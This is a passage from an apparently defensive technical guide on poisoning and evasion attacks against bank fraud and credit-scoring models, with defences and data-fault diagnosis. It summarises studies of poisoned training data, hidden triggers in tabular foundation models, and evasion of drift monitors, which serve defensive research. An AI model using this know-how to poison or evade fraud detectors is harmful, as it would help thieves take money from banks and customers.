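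Paladini and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge of the bank's system, the attacker had only some of the victims' past transfers and a substitute model trained on the older data set.
- With partial knowledge, the attacker also knew which features the bank's model used and when the bank retrained it.
- With full knowledge, the attacker had an exact copy of the model and its training data.

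The researchers tested six fraud models and three attack strategies, from cautious to greedy. The table shows the average amount stolen across the three strategies when the bank retrained every two weeks. The countermeasure is their own defence.

| Fraud model | No knowledge, no defence | No knowledge, with countermeasure | Full knowledge, no defence | Full knowledge, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
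| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |

An attacker with no knowledge stole about five times as much from a bank using a support vector machine as from one using a random forest. Partial knowledge raised the average amount stolen for four models and lowered it for two. An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, because they could test every theft on a copy of the model first.

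Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks generally made little difference, except when an attacker with full knowledge targeted the neural network. In that case, thefts reached €729,000 to €914,000, almost double the amounts with retraining every two weeks.

The countermeasure trains the model on artificial frauds. At each retraining, the bank copies some genuine transfers and changes details that a thief could not easily match, such as the recipient's account and the IP address. It keeps the copies that the current model wrongly accepts and labels them as fraud for training. This reduced the amount stolen by up to 100%, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but the thefts stopped completely in only five of the 36 combinations of model, strategy and limited attacker knowledge. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the reduction was between 18% and 84%. In one case, using the random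 forest with an anomaly detector, the attacker stole 32% more than without the countermeasure.

The countermeasure also increased false positives by 13% to 83%. A model that wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 genuine transfers would wrongly flag about 670 to 4,100 more. The countermeasure worked mainly by blocking the first theft, before the attacker had poisoned any training data. Once a theft had succeeded, the model remained poor at detecting later ones.

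The simulated losses are probably higher than a real bank would suffer. In the simulation, no customer notices the missing money and complains, so the wrong labels never get corrected. The attacker's substitute model also uses data from the same bank, which a real attacker would struggle to obtain.

It is also unclear how much of the money the attacker gained through poisoning. The published rates imply that only about 55 to 115 thefts, or at most 0.024% of all transfers, entered the data in each run where the attacker had limited knowledge. Accepted thefts also became part of the customer's recorded history, which the models use to assess later transfers, so even a model that was never retrained might have begun to accept larger thefts. Paladini and colleagues did not report a comparison with such a model, so their results cannot separate this effect from that of poisoning.

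### Newer attacks on tabular models

Later work confirms that a few records can be enough, although this depends heavily on the model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) used 30 public data sets, each with up to 2,400 labelled records for the model to learn from. Alparslan replaced one of these records with a mislabelled copy of the case under attack, then checked whether the model's correct prediction for that case became wrong.

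| Model | Correct predictions that one bad record reversed |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 99% |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 65% |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 53% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |

For the two foundation models, the average AUC on all other cases changed by no more than 0.001. On a credit data set, one bad record reversed only 3% of TabICL's correct predictions and 15% of TabPFN's, but three bad records reversed 90% of TabICL's and 73% of TabPFN's. All the models used default settings, and Alparslan notes that stricter settings might make the trained models harder to attack. A production model trained on millions of records would also usually have more unpoisoned records close to the target.

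Tabular foundation models carry an additional risk if they read their labelled examples from a live database. A bad record then affects the next prediction without any retraining, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested hidden triggers on network-intrusion data in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*. When 10 of 2,000 records were poisoned, TabPFN classified 96% of attacks containing the trigger as harmless, and TabICL classified 99.7% as harmless. But one version of the trigger set some features ten standard deviations above their mean, which a simple range check would catch. When the attacker could only choose which real, correctly labelled records the model saw, accuracy did not fall consistently.

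*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) used more realistic triggers, keeping every poisoned value within its normal range, and reached success rates of up to 100% on five tabular data sets with four types of model, including XGBoost. The attacker had full access to the training data, which few fraudsters have.

The insurance study by Kühlem and colleagues, which used two public data sets, gives the best reason to doubt that such results carry over to fraud. On a model that predicts health-insurance claims, a single added record roughly halved the predicted claim for an identical customer. On models that detect car-insurance fraud, most attacks needed more than 200 identical records in a training set of about 12,300. When the added records varied, as they must to look natural, the boosted-tree model was barely affected.

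Those fraud models flagged almost half of all claims, an unusually high share, which may have made them harder to attack. Their settings also limited how closely they could fit small groups of records. A more complex version of the boosted-tree model was much easier to attack. In all the fraud experiments, overall precision and recall stayed the same even after 1,000 records were added, so a bank could not have used either measure to tell a successful attack from a failed one.

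### Honest mistakes leave the same records

Suppose the bank in the gift-card example has 200 frauds that customers never noticed, besides the 2,000 it knows about. The bank labels these 200 as genuine in its training data, so they can lower the scores of similar payments just as the gang's 200 purchases did, although nobody intended to change the model. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) calls this problem "hidden fraud". The errors don't cancel out, because they all mark fraud as genuine and are more common for some kinds of case than for others.

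Checking the records alone cannot prove an attack, because a tool that searches for poisoned data will also find ordinary errors, which are probably far more common in most banks. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as accounts that share a device or a burst of similar payments just before each retraining. The bank can protect its model without this evidence by leaving doubtful records out of training while investigators look into them.

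### Controlling who can change the data

The first defence is to restrict who can write to the training data and to record where each label came from, who set it and when. If a bank discovers that a broker has been submitting false records, it can use this information to remove all of that broker's records and retrain the model. Alparslan recommends read-only access for everyone who does not need to record cases. For models that read a live database, Alparslan also recommends logging the examples behind each prediction, so that deleting a bad record does not remove the evidence.

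The cost is mainly storage and administration. But access control does not restrict the data that customers add to the training set every time they make a payment. The attacker in the study by Paladini and colleagues could not edit any labels, because the bank's own system assigned them all.

### Waiting before trusting a label

A bank can wait for a fixed period before it labels an undisputed payment as genuine. With label delays like those at Ant International, a bank that waited 30 days would mislabel as genuine about 34 of every 100 frauds that are eventually reported. Waiting 90 days would reduce that to about six.

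The simulated attack on the Italian bank lasted two months, so a 90-day wait would have kept every theft out of the training data until the attack was over. The thefts would still have entered the customers' histories, unless the bank applied the same delay to them.

Waiting means the model learns about new behaviour later. This delay can do little harm, since more data helped the fraud model at BPCE more than newer data did. A bank can also use confirmed frauds immediately and delay only the undisputed payments, but the newest data will then contain a disproportionate share of frauds, and the scores will need recalibration.

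Waiting does not help detect poisoned data when nobody will dispute the payments. In the gift-card example, the gang owns the cards, so its 200 purchases will look genuine after 30 days and still look genuine after three years.

### Searching for suspicious records

Outlier detection flags records that differ from the rest. It can find crude attacks and data faults, but it can miss a careful attacker who imitates normal customers. Paladini and colleagues tried two outlier detectors against their attack, and neither helped consistently. With one detector, an attacker with no knowledge of the system stole on average 19% less from the support vector machine but 46% more from the random forest. The researchers attributed such differences to the random choice of victims. Tajalli and colleagues also found that their triggers evaded common outlier detectors.

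A nearest-neighbour check compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. If nine out of ten similar payments are labelled genuine and one is labelled fraud, the check marks the fraud label as doubtful. This works for isolated errors but can fail badly when mislabelled records outnumber correctly labelled ones. In the gift-card example, 230 records in the group are labelled genuine and 20 are labelled fraud. The check would probably mark the 20 real frauds as errors, and a bank that corrected them automatically would end up labelling all 250 records genuine, as the gang intended.

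Searching for exact copies takes less computation. Before each prediction, Alparslan checked whether the labelled examples included a duplicate of the new case. The check found every poisoned record in the experiment and raised a false alarm for about 2% of ordinary cases. It would miss a record that differed even slightly from the case under attack.

More elaborate methods train a model and look for labels that are hard to fit. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that their success depends heavily on the model's quality, which is a weakness if the model has learned from the poisoned data. These methods also tend to flag unusual but correct records, which a fraud model needs in order to recognise rare kinds of fraud.

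### Training with and without part of the data

A leave-out test measures how much a set of records affects the model. The bank trains one model on all the data and another that leaves out the records from, say, one week, one broker or one group of merchants, and compares the two models' scores. Without the 200 gang purchases, the score for the gift-card group rises from 8% back to 40%. A jump this large from so few records would justify an investigation, even if each record looked normal.

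The main drawback is computing time. Leaving out each week of a year in turn takes 52 extra training runs, and testing thousands of merchants the same way would take thousands. Influence methods estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining, but the standard versions need a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, so they don't apply directly to the decision trees that many banks use.

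The test can also miss an attack if the bank divides the data wrongly. If the 200 purchases came from 20 shops with ten purchases each, leaving out one shop would raise the score only to 20/240, or 8.3%. The bank would have to group the shops by owner, or the payments by device, to see the full effect.

### Training that limits the effect of each record

A bank can limit the damage from bad records without finding them. The easiest way is to make the model use larger groups. If every group in a decision tree had to contain at least 1,000 payments, the 50 gift-card purchases would share a score with many others, and 200 bad records would have less effect. But the model would also be slower to detect a small new fraud scheme.

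Partitioned training gives a mathematical guarantee that a limited number of poisoned records cannot change a decision. The bank splits its data into, for example, 100 parts, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. If 70 models vote to block a payment and 30 vote to approve it, an attacker would have to change at least 20 votes to prevent a majority for blocking. Because each record can affect only one model, up to 19 poisoned records cannot change the decision, whatever they contain.

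This guarantee is weak against someone who can make hundreds of payments. The bank can strengthen it by putting all of a customer's payments in the same part, so that the limit applies to 19 customers instead of 19 payments. But with 2,000 frauds in total, each model would be trained on only about 20, which is very few.

Other methods calculate the worst damage that a given amount of poisoning could do. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) covers models that learn through many small adjustments to their parameters, such as neural networks, but not standard boosted trees such as XGBoost. Bose and colleagues cover attackers who adapt while the model is learning, but so far they have calculated the worst damage only for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers. All these guarantees depend on an assumption about how much of the data the attacker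 controls, which a bank cannot reliably measure.

### When the reference data become contaminated

An attacker who can alter a drift monitor's reference data can hide a change from the monitor. This is easiest with a rolling reference, in which the bank compares each month's data with the previous month's.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a month, and 10% of them have a certain profile, such as a short employment history and a high stated income. A dishonest broker raises that share by two percentage points a month for a year, until it reaches 34%. If the PSI is calculated with one bin for the profile and another for everyone else, it never exceeds 0.0041 from one month to the next. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 15% of the time. But between the original month and the final one, the PSI is 0.37, well above the traditional threshold of 0.25.

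Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a drift monitor would miss even with unlimited data, depending on the reference data it compares new data with. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one misses any pattern that repeats every week. A monitor with a fixed reference misses a repeating pattern if the pattern is as long as the monitoring window and its average matches the reference. A monitor whose reference keeps growing misses only changes that finish before monitoring begins and leave the later data equal to the initial average.

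Combining monitors narrows these gaps, because a change goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. A bank can keep a rolling reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect slow changes, with the fixed reference write-protected and its records checked before storage. The fixed reference will also trigger alarms about harmless changes in customers and the economy, and these alarms will become more frequent as it ages. Before replacing it, staff should compare the new reference with the old one. Otherwise the replacement will hide any slow contamination that has already occurred.

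### Testing each new model on protected cases

A bank can also check what a new model has learned before putting it into production. This requires a test set of cases whose outcomes investigators have confirmed by hand. Nobody who supplies training data should be able to change these cases, and the bank must never train on them.

An ordinary test set is not enough, because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same errors. If it includes some of the gang's gift-card payments, the test counts the poisoned model's approvals of them as correct. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a related problem in a study of 870,514 apps, where removing or correcting suspicious training labels never improved the model's measured AUC. One reason was that the test labels contained the same kinds of error, so the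 test could not show the full benefit of better training data.

The bank should compare the old and new models group by group, since the overall AUC can hide a targeted attack. The old model blocks all 20 confirmed gift-card frauds in the test set, while the new one blocks none. The bank can then keep the old model while it investigates. A simple rule is to review every confirmed fraud that the old model blocked and the new one would approve.

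Checking 5,000 cases by hand at ten minutes each takes about 830 hours, or roughly five months of one investigator's time. The hand-checked set also needs regular additions, because testing on it cannot reveal a weakness to a fraud scheme that it does not contain.

Comparing a new model only with the previous one has the same weakness as using a rolling reference. If each new version misses one more of the 20 gift-card frauds, no single change looks serious, but after ten versions the model misses half of them. The bank should also set a minimum recall for each important group and compare new models with a trusted older version.

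A model with a hidden trigger can pass all of these tests, because the protected cases are unlikely to contain the trigger. The bank's main defense against this kind of attack is controlling who can add to its training data.

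## Detecting and resisting inputs crafted to deceive the model

In an evasion attack, fraudsters search for payments that the current model will approve. They do not need to poison the data used to train the next model, so protecting that data does not stop them. A bank can make evasion harder through its choice of features and models. It can also look for the failed attempts that attackers often make while searching for an input that works.

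### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually describe evasion as a search for the smallest change that reverses the model's decision. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, write it as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ y and x′ ∈ V

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and d is the distance between them. The model's decision on the altered input is f(x′), and y is the correct decision. V is the set of valid inputs, which excludes negative amounts, for example.

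A fraudster cares about money rather than distance. Kazoom and colleagues also give a version that weighs the attacker's gain U against the cost c of the changes:

maximise U − c subject to x′ ∈ A

A realistic test should include only inputs that the attacker can actually produce. Suppose a fraudster with a stolen card expects a €1,000 purchase to have a 10% chance of approval, a €300 purchase 60% and a €50 purchase 95%. The average takings are €100, €180 and €47.50, so the fraudster does best with €300, even though a smaller change from the original €1,000 plan is possible and a €50 purchase is more likely to be approved.

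### Why payments and loans differ from images

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can change almost any pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Attackers have much less freedom to change a payment or loan application while keeping it valid.

Many fraud features summarise past behaviour, so an attacker can change them only indirectly. Suppose a customer's payments today already total €240. An attack method designed for images might find that the model would accept another payment if the day's total were €200, but another payment can only raise the total.

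Other features have to agree with each other. The monthly instalment on a loan depends on the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A 36-month loan of $10,000 at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of $332. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the instalment at $332, the lender can reject the record without running the model, because the correct instalment is $299.

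Attackers cannot change or see every feature a model uses. An applicant cannot edit a credit bureau's file, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that fraudsters do not usually know how much fraud a payment terminal has had recently. Trial and error is also expensive, since each attempt needs a stolen or cloned card. Even an accepted payment gives the fraudster only limited information, because an investigator may still block the card later.

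In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues tested three attack methods developed for images. They gave the attacker an advantage by assuming that an insider could feed finished features directly into the bank's system. Two of the methods succeeded at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of their inputs also fooled another model.

### Six fraud detectors at one bank

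For their main experiment, Carminati and colleagues designed an attack that works with complete transfers. They added artificial frauds to about a million real online transfers from one banking group, from 2012–13 and 2014–15. The simulated attacker controlled the victims' accounts and had at least a month of each victim's past transfers. The attacker could choose only the amount and time of each theft, and went ahead only if a substitute model accepted it. The bank's system calculated the features from a real sequence of transfers, so the feasibility constraints were built in.

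The ranges below cover three strategies, from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. An attacker with partial knowledge knew which features the detector used, as in the poisoning study by Paladini and colleagues.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Thefts missed, no knowledge | Thefts missed, partial knowledge | Attacks on a victim detected, no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 52–65% | 68–93% |
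| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 73–93% | 26–69% |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | 10% | 54–84% | 64–90% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 85–93% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer (the bank's own system) | 89% | 75–95% | Not tested | 6–26% |

The paper's headline evasion rate is 60% to 100%, although individual results were as low as 45%. Partial knowledge usually added little. An attacker with full knowledge was never caught, but had to skip every theft that the detector would flag, which limited the amount stolen. Against the random forest, with five transfers per victim, the attacker stole €7.7 million with full knowledge and €8.1 million with none.

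Banksealer missed 89% of ordinary artificial frauds (first column), so its poor results under attack are weak evidence about the attack itself. The attack had a real effect on the random forest, which went from missing 4% of frauds to missing about 60%.

The random forest still detected most of the attacks, because each additional theft from a victim is another chance of detection. For the same reason, a few large transfers worked better than many small ones. Against the random forest, an attacker with no knowledge obtained 34% of the target amount with five transfers per victim and 16% with 20.

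Even the attacker with no knowledge had older data from the same bank, which probably made the attack more successful. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the risk of detection makes the attack unattractive against a random forest.

### Fake purchases on Taobao

In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform* (2019), Guo, Li and colleagues tested a neural network that the Chinese shopping site Taobao was already using to detect fake purchases. Some sellers arrange these purchases to push their products up the rankings.

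The model's features included how often a customer had interacted with each product category in the past 30 days, for example by adding an item to the basket. The simulated attacker could only add interactions, not change prices or suspicion scores based on past transactions. Taobao's experts checked a sample of the changes and confirmed that fraudsters could make them. But the attacks used the model's exact scores or its internal workings, which an outsider would not normally see.

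Average precision (essentially PR-AUC) fell from 0.89 to 0.43 when the attacker could add 20 interactions, and to 0.24 with 30. Fake purchases with any recorded interactions had an average of 377, so adding 20 increases the count by about 5%.

Guo and colleagues then used adversarial training, which adds altered frauds, correctly labeled, to the training data. Average precision stayed at or above 0.859 under every attack they tried, including stronger attacks than those used in training. On unaltered data it fell only from 0.892 to 0.890. Taobao adopted this training for its live detector in November 2018, but the paper does not report whether the detector then caught more fraud.

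### High success rates on public data

Newer studies report higher success rates, often with weaker constraints on the attack. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on a public set of 284,807 card payments, reducing its recall from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded it, 34 also evaded a random forest.

Fok and colleagues did not restrict their attack to feasible transactions. The attack shifted every feature by 2.2, moving one from −0.15 to −2.35. Most of the features are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original data, so nobody can tell whether any real payment would have these values.

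The results are also hard to explain. In a logistic regression, shifting the inputs further in the same direction keeps lowering the log-odds of fraud at a constant rate, so a large enough shift should hide every fraud. But Fok and colleagues found that recall stayed at 56% however large the shift, so an unreported limit or an error probably affected the attack.

Kazoom and colleagues tested an attack designed to need only a model's decisions, not its scores. On a public data set of credit card applications, it succeeded against seven trained models 96% to 98% of the time. The attack kept values within valid ranges and categories, but it could change features that applicants don't control. It also chose what to change using SHAP values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction. Calculating these values takes far more access to the model than a rejected applicant has.

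Adversarial attacks that ignore basic validity rules can produce nonsensical records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack produced values up to 247,739 for a feature that should contain only category codes. The constrained version of the attack kept the records valid.

### How much constraints change the results

A researcher can enforce constraints by running an ordinary attack and then discarding invalid records, or by keeping every record valid during the attack. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *FraudBench* that this choice can reverse the conclusion. On LendingClub loans, discarding invalid records left an average of 3.7 successful changes, which makes the model look safe. When the attack recalculated the instalment at each step and changed only fields that a borrower can influence, it produced 2,832 valid changes.

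On IEEE-CIS, the public set of online transactions that Solozobov also used, the attack produced 94 successful changes when it kept the categories valid. That number fell to about four when the attacker could change only features a fraudster might control. The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC on these data sets and on Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments.

| Data set | No attack | Unconstrained attack | Valid records, only controllable features changed |
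|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 |
| LendingClub | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 |

The LendingClub model depends heavily on information that borrowers supply or choose, such as income and loan amount. The IEEE-CIS model relies more on features that fraudsters cannot change, so restricting attacks to realistic changes removes most of the damage.

Even the last column probably overstates the danger. About 20% of the LendingClub loans defaulted, so random scores would give a PR-AUC of about 0.20. The lower result of 0.105 suggests that the attack also made reliable borrowers look risky, and no applicant would deliberately make themselves look riskier.

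Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran more than 200 evaluations of neural networks in *TabularBench*. They found that, with standard training, a model's resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict its resistance to attacks that preserved the relations between features. A lender that chose a model based on an unconstrained test could therefore pick the wrong one.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing false applications. On about 396,000 LendingClub loans, unconstrained attacks reduced AUC from about 0.90 to 0.74–0.78. Attacks limited to features such as income, debt and loan purpose reduced it only to 0.86–0.88.

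The starting AUC of 0.90 is suspiciously high. Shoeibi and colleagues reached only about 0.65 on loans from the same lender, so one of the features may reveal the outcome. The attack could also change income without changing the debt-to-income ratio, and a lender could detect that inconsistency.

### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training has the best evidence, but it does not work for every model. Simonetto and colleagues measured accuracy on LendingClub loans for five types of neural network:

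| Model | Standard training, no attack | Standard training, under attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

It worked very well for two models, helped one a little and ruined the other two. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, it raised PR-AUC under realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on LendingClub, and by 0.04 to 0.08 on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

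Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that protection carried over well between two similar attacks but poorly to random corruption of the inputs. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results.

Some of the results look implausibly high. After adversarial training, AUC under attack reached 0.95 to 0.98, higher than on unaltered data. The altered inputs probably contained traces of the true outcome, which the models learned to recognise. A real applicant's false statements would not contain these traces.

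Choosing features that are hard to manipulate helps protect a model without requiring its developers to predict the attack. For example, a lender can replace stated income with payroll records. Obtaining these records costs money, slows down applications and can exclude people who are paid in cash. Dropping a feature instead of replacing it can make the model less accurate.

A monotonic constraint forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Without it, a model might give a loan of €10,100 a lower risk than one of €10,000 because of a chance pattern in the training data. The constraint prevents this, but it does not stop applicants from overstating their income. It can reduce accuracy if the real relation changes direction. Neither TabularBench nor FraudBench measured its effect, so it is unclear how much evasion it prevents.

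Combining several models helps only if an attacker cannot find an input that fools them all. Zeng and colleagues combined logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. Under realistic attack on the IEEE-CIS dataset, this ensemble had a PR-AUC of 0.030, compared with 0.412 for the neural network alone. This result does not support using ensembles, but the comparison is hard to interpret because their main attack needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, and XGBoost's does not.

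Cutting off extreme values before scoring did not help either, and on IEEE-CIS it lowered PR-AUC under attack from 0.412 to 0.367. According to *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), methods that guarantee robustness mathematically often scale poorly to data with many features and mixed constraints.

Manual review can use information that the model lacks, such as a phone call to the cardholder. It also makes probing less informative, because the reviewer decides after the payment. But a lender that reviews 600 borderline applications a month at 20 minutes each needs 200 hours of staff time, more than one full-time employee can provide.

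All of these defences have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Lunghi and colleagues warn that a bank that overestimates the threat will accept more false alarms or miss more ordinary fraud in return for protection it does not need.

### Signs of probing in live traffic

An attacker who cannot see the model has to learn from its decisions, which can leave a pattern across many cases even if each case looks normal.

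Small test payments can go undetected if the model only uses features calculated per card. Suppose an online charity normally receives four payments under €2 an hour and suddenly receives 40, each from a different card. Each card's history shows just one small payment, so the bank also has to count payments by merchant, device and network address. Lunghi and colleagues note that an attacker with enough cards could get around any limit on attempts per card by using each card only once.

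Resubmitted applications can reveal attempts to find inputs that the model will approve. Suppose an applicant states an income of €28,000, is rejected, and applies again within the hour with €31,000 and then €34,000. A lender that treats these as separate applications may approve the last one, whereas linking them would let it ask for proof of income. Some edits are honest, such as correcting a monthly figure entered as an annual one, so an edit alone should not lead to rejection. The lender can also track how often rejected applicants change each field and how many are then approved. A sudden rise in either may mean that a broker or website is spreading advice about the model.

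Scores may also crowd just under the threshold. Suppose a lender rejects applicants with an estimated default risk above 10%. Of 10,000 applications a month, about 500 normally score between 9% and 10%. If 100 applicants who would have scored slightly above 10% adjust their answers to score just below it, the number rises to 600. Chance variation has a standard deviation of about 22, so an increase of 100 is a clear signal. But the PSI is only 0.002 if the threshold lies between two of ten bins that each normally hold 10% of applications.

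Crowding can have innocent causes. Models based on decision trees often give many applicants exactly the same score, and a change in the lender's marketing can bring in more borderline cases. But if the lender lowers the threshold to 8% and the crowd moves to just below 8%, applicants are probably responding to the rule.

Links between accounts can reveal a group that spreads its attempts across many identities. Forty applications from one phone, or transfers from ten customers to the same new account, deserve investigation. Families and advice centres also share devices, so the bank needs to know what is normal for each type of link. When malware makes the transfer from the victim's own computer, as in one of the fraud schemes Carminati and colleagues describe, device links don't connect the thefts, and the recipient's account may be the only link between them.

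Simple signs of fraud become less useful once attackers know about them. In Taobao's data, 67% of fake purchases had no recorded interactions with any product category, compared with 4% of genuine purchases. But when Guo and colleagues let the attacker add 20 interactions to such fake purchases, 85% of those the model had previously caught went undetected.

### False information and real improvement

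Applicants can change their data to get approved without deceiving the lender. In the US, lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Someone who learns that their card balances are too high, pays them down and applies again has done what the lender wanted.

Other applicants lie, for example by overstating their income. Still others make their data look better without lying, even though their finances have barely changed. A borrower might pay off a card just before the bank reports the balance to the credit bureau, then borrow the same amount again the next day.

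A model may be unable to distinguish a borrower who lowers card balances to deceive it from one who has really paid off debt. Niewzwaag and colleagues counted lower card balances as an attack and kept each loan's recorded outcome the same, so they assumed that reducing debt never reduces risk. That assumption may be wrong when the borrower has really paid off debt.

Repayment records can show whether changes in applicants' data more often reflect lower risk or are only cosmetic. Suppose applicants who use 60% of their card limits default 10% of the time, and those who use 20% default 4% of the time. A lender finds 1,000 borrowers who went from 60% to 20% shortly before applying. About 40 of them will default if their risk fell to that of other borrowers at 20%, and about 100 will if the change was only cosmetic. The difference is far larger than chance variation, but the lender may have to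 wait two years to see it.

Lenders can catch lies faster by checking the information applicants provide. Payroll records can show whether a stated income is true, and several months of card balances can show whether a reduction in card debt lasted. Lenders can also use the average balance over six months in their models instead of the latest balance, so that applicants have to keep their debt down to benefit.

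Retraining alone can penalise honest applicants for other people's lies. Suppose many borrowers who earn €30,000 start to state €36,000. The retrained model will assign more risk to a stated income of €36,000 than before, and people who really earn that amount will receive worse scores.

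## Telling drift, faulty data and attacks apart

A change in customers' behaviour, a broken data feed and an attack can all trigger the same alert, because a drift monitor measures how far the data have moved but doesn't identify the cause. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, puts drifted, corrupted and malicious inputs in a single category, "out-of-distribution" data. A bank has to tell these causes apart before it responds, because retraining helps with some of the problems and makes others worse.

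Suppose again that the share of payments above the fraud threshold falls from 1% to 0.6% over a weekend:

| Possible cause | Effect of retraining on the weekend's data |
|---|---|
| Customers have permanently changed how they shop | The model adjusts to the new behaviour |
| A feed has stopped updating | The model learns from wrong values and makes new errors once the feed recovers |
| A gang has found payments that get low scores, and nobody has disputed them yet | The model learns to treat the gang's frauds as genuine |
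| A new rule blocks risky payments before the model scores them | The model loses examples of the frauds that the rule stops |

Retraining has risks even when the drift is real. *TRACE* (2026) warns that a model trained on shifted inputs can perform unpredictably on the original population, even if the same inputs still carry the same risk.

It makes sense to start with quick checks that need no labels, because an undetected data fault would distort all the later checks. In the example, the bank normally flags 1,000 of 100,000 payments on a Sunday, but this Sunday it flagged 600.

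### Checking the data first

Four simple checks catch many data faults:

- A schema check confirms that every expected field is present and has the right type, such as a number for the amount.
- A range check looks for impossible values, such as a negative age.
- A freshness check compares the time of each table's last update with its schedule.
- A missing-value check compares the share of empty fields with the usual share.

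In the example, the data pass every check except freshness. The table that counts each card's payments over the past 24 hours stopped updating at 23:00 on Friday. A card with a burst of payments on Sunday still has its low count from Friday, so its score is too low.

Data can pass these checks and still be wrong. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023), which describes data validation at Meta, calls schema checks necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines use them and still have many data faults. Before retraining, Meta's system also compares summaries of each new batch of data with those of earlier batches. The first methods its developers adapted raised too many false alarms, so they built a more precise one.

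Text fields are especially prone to false alarms. For example, a check against a list of known merchant codes raises an alert for every new merchant. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) instead infers the pattern that valid entries follow. If every code consists of a letter and six digits, the check accepts a new merchant but rejects a date in the wrong column.

Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, had a serious fault that such checks could easily miss. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax changed the code on a scoring server on 17 March 2022, and until 8 April some scoring models calculated date-based features from a fixed date instead of the current one. Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Thousands may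 have been offered worse credit terms.

The wrong features had plausible values, so a range check would probably have passed them. A freshness check on the date used in the calculation would have flagged the error the next day. A lender that bought the scores could not see that date, but it could have compared the scores with another bureau's for the same applicants. If it had retrained its own model on data from those three weeks, the training data would have included scores that made some borrowers look riskier than they were.

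The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into production. Equifax accepted the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings. The CFPB's case summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, gives the penalty as $15 million. Most of the order concerns how Equifax handled consumers' disputes, so the penalty is a poor measure of the cost of the coding error.

### Recomputing the live features

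Many banks calculate features with one program for live payments and another for training data. The two programs can handle time zones, currencies or refunds differently. To find such errors, the bank stores the features used for each live score and later recomputes them from the raw records.

The recomputation should use only records that were available when the payment arrived. Otherwise the new count could include a payment recorded a minute later, and the bank would find a difference even though nothing was faulty.

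In the example, the live and recomputed counts differ for 8% of payments. With the correct counts, the same model flags 900 payments, so the stale table accounts for 300 of the 400 missing alerts. The other 100 probably have another cause, since chance variation in the number of alerts has a standard deviation of only about 32. The team could easily miss that cause if it stopped investigating after finding the stale table.

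Recomputing features offline cannot reveal an error in a source that the live and offline programs both use. A lender that received wrong scores from Equifax would have found that its live and offline features matched perfectly, because both contained the same wrong scores.

### Breaking the change down by group

The next step is to compare channels, regions, merchants and model versions. If alerts fall only under a new model version, the release is the likely cause. If they fall only in one region, the team can check that region's feed and its public holidays.

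In the example, the shortfall is similar across regions and model versions, but not across types of purchase:

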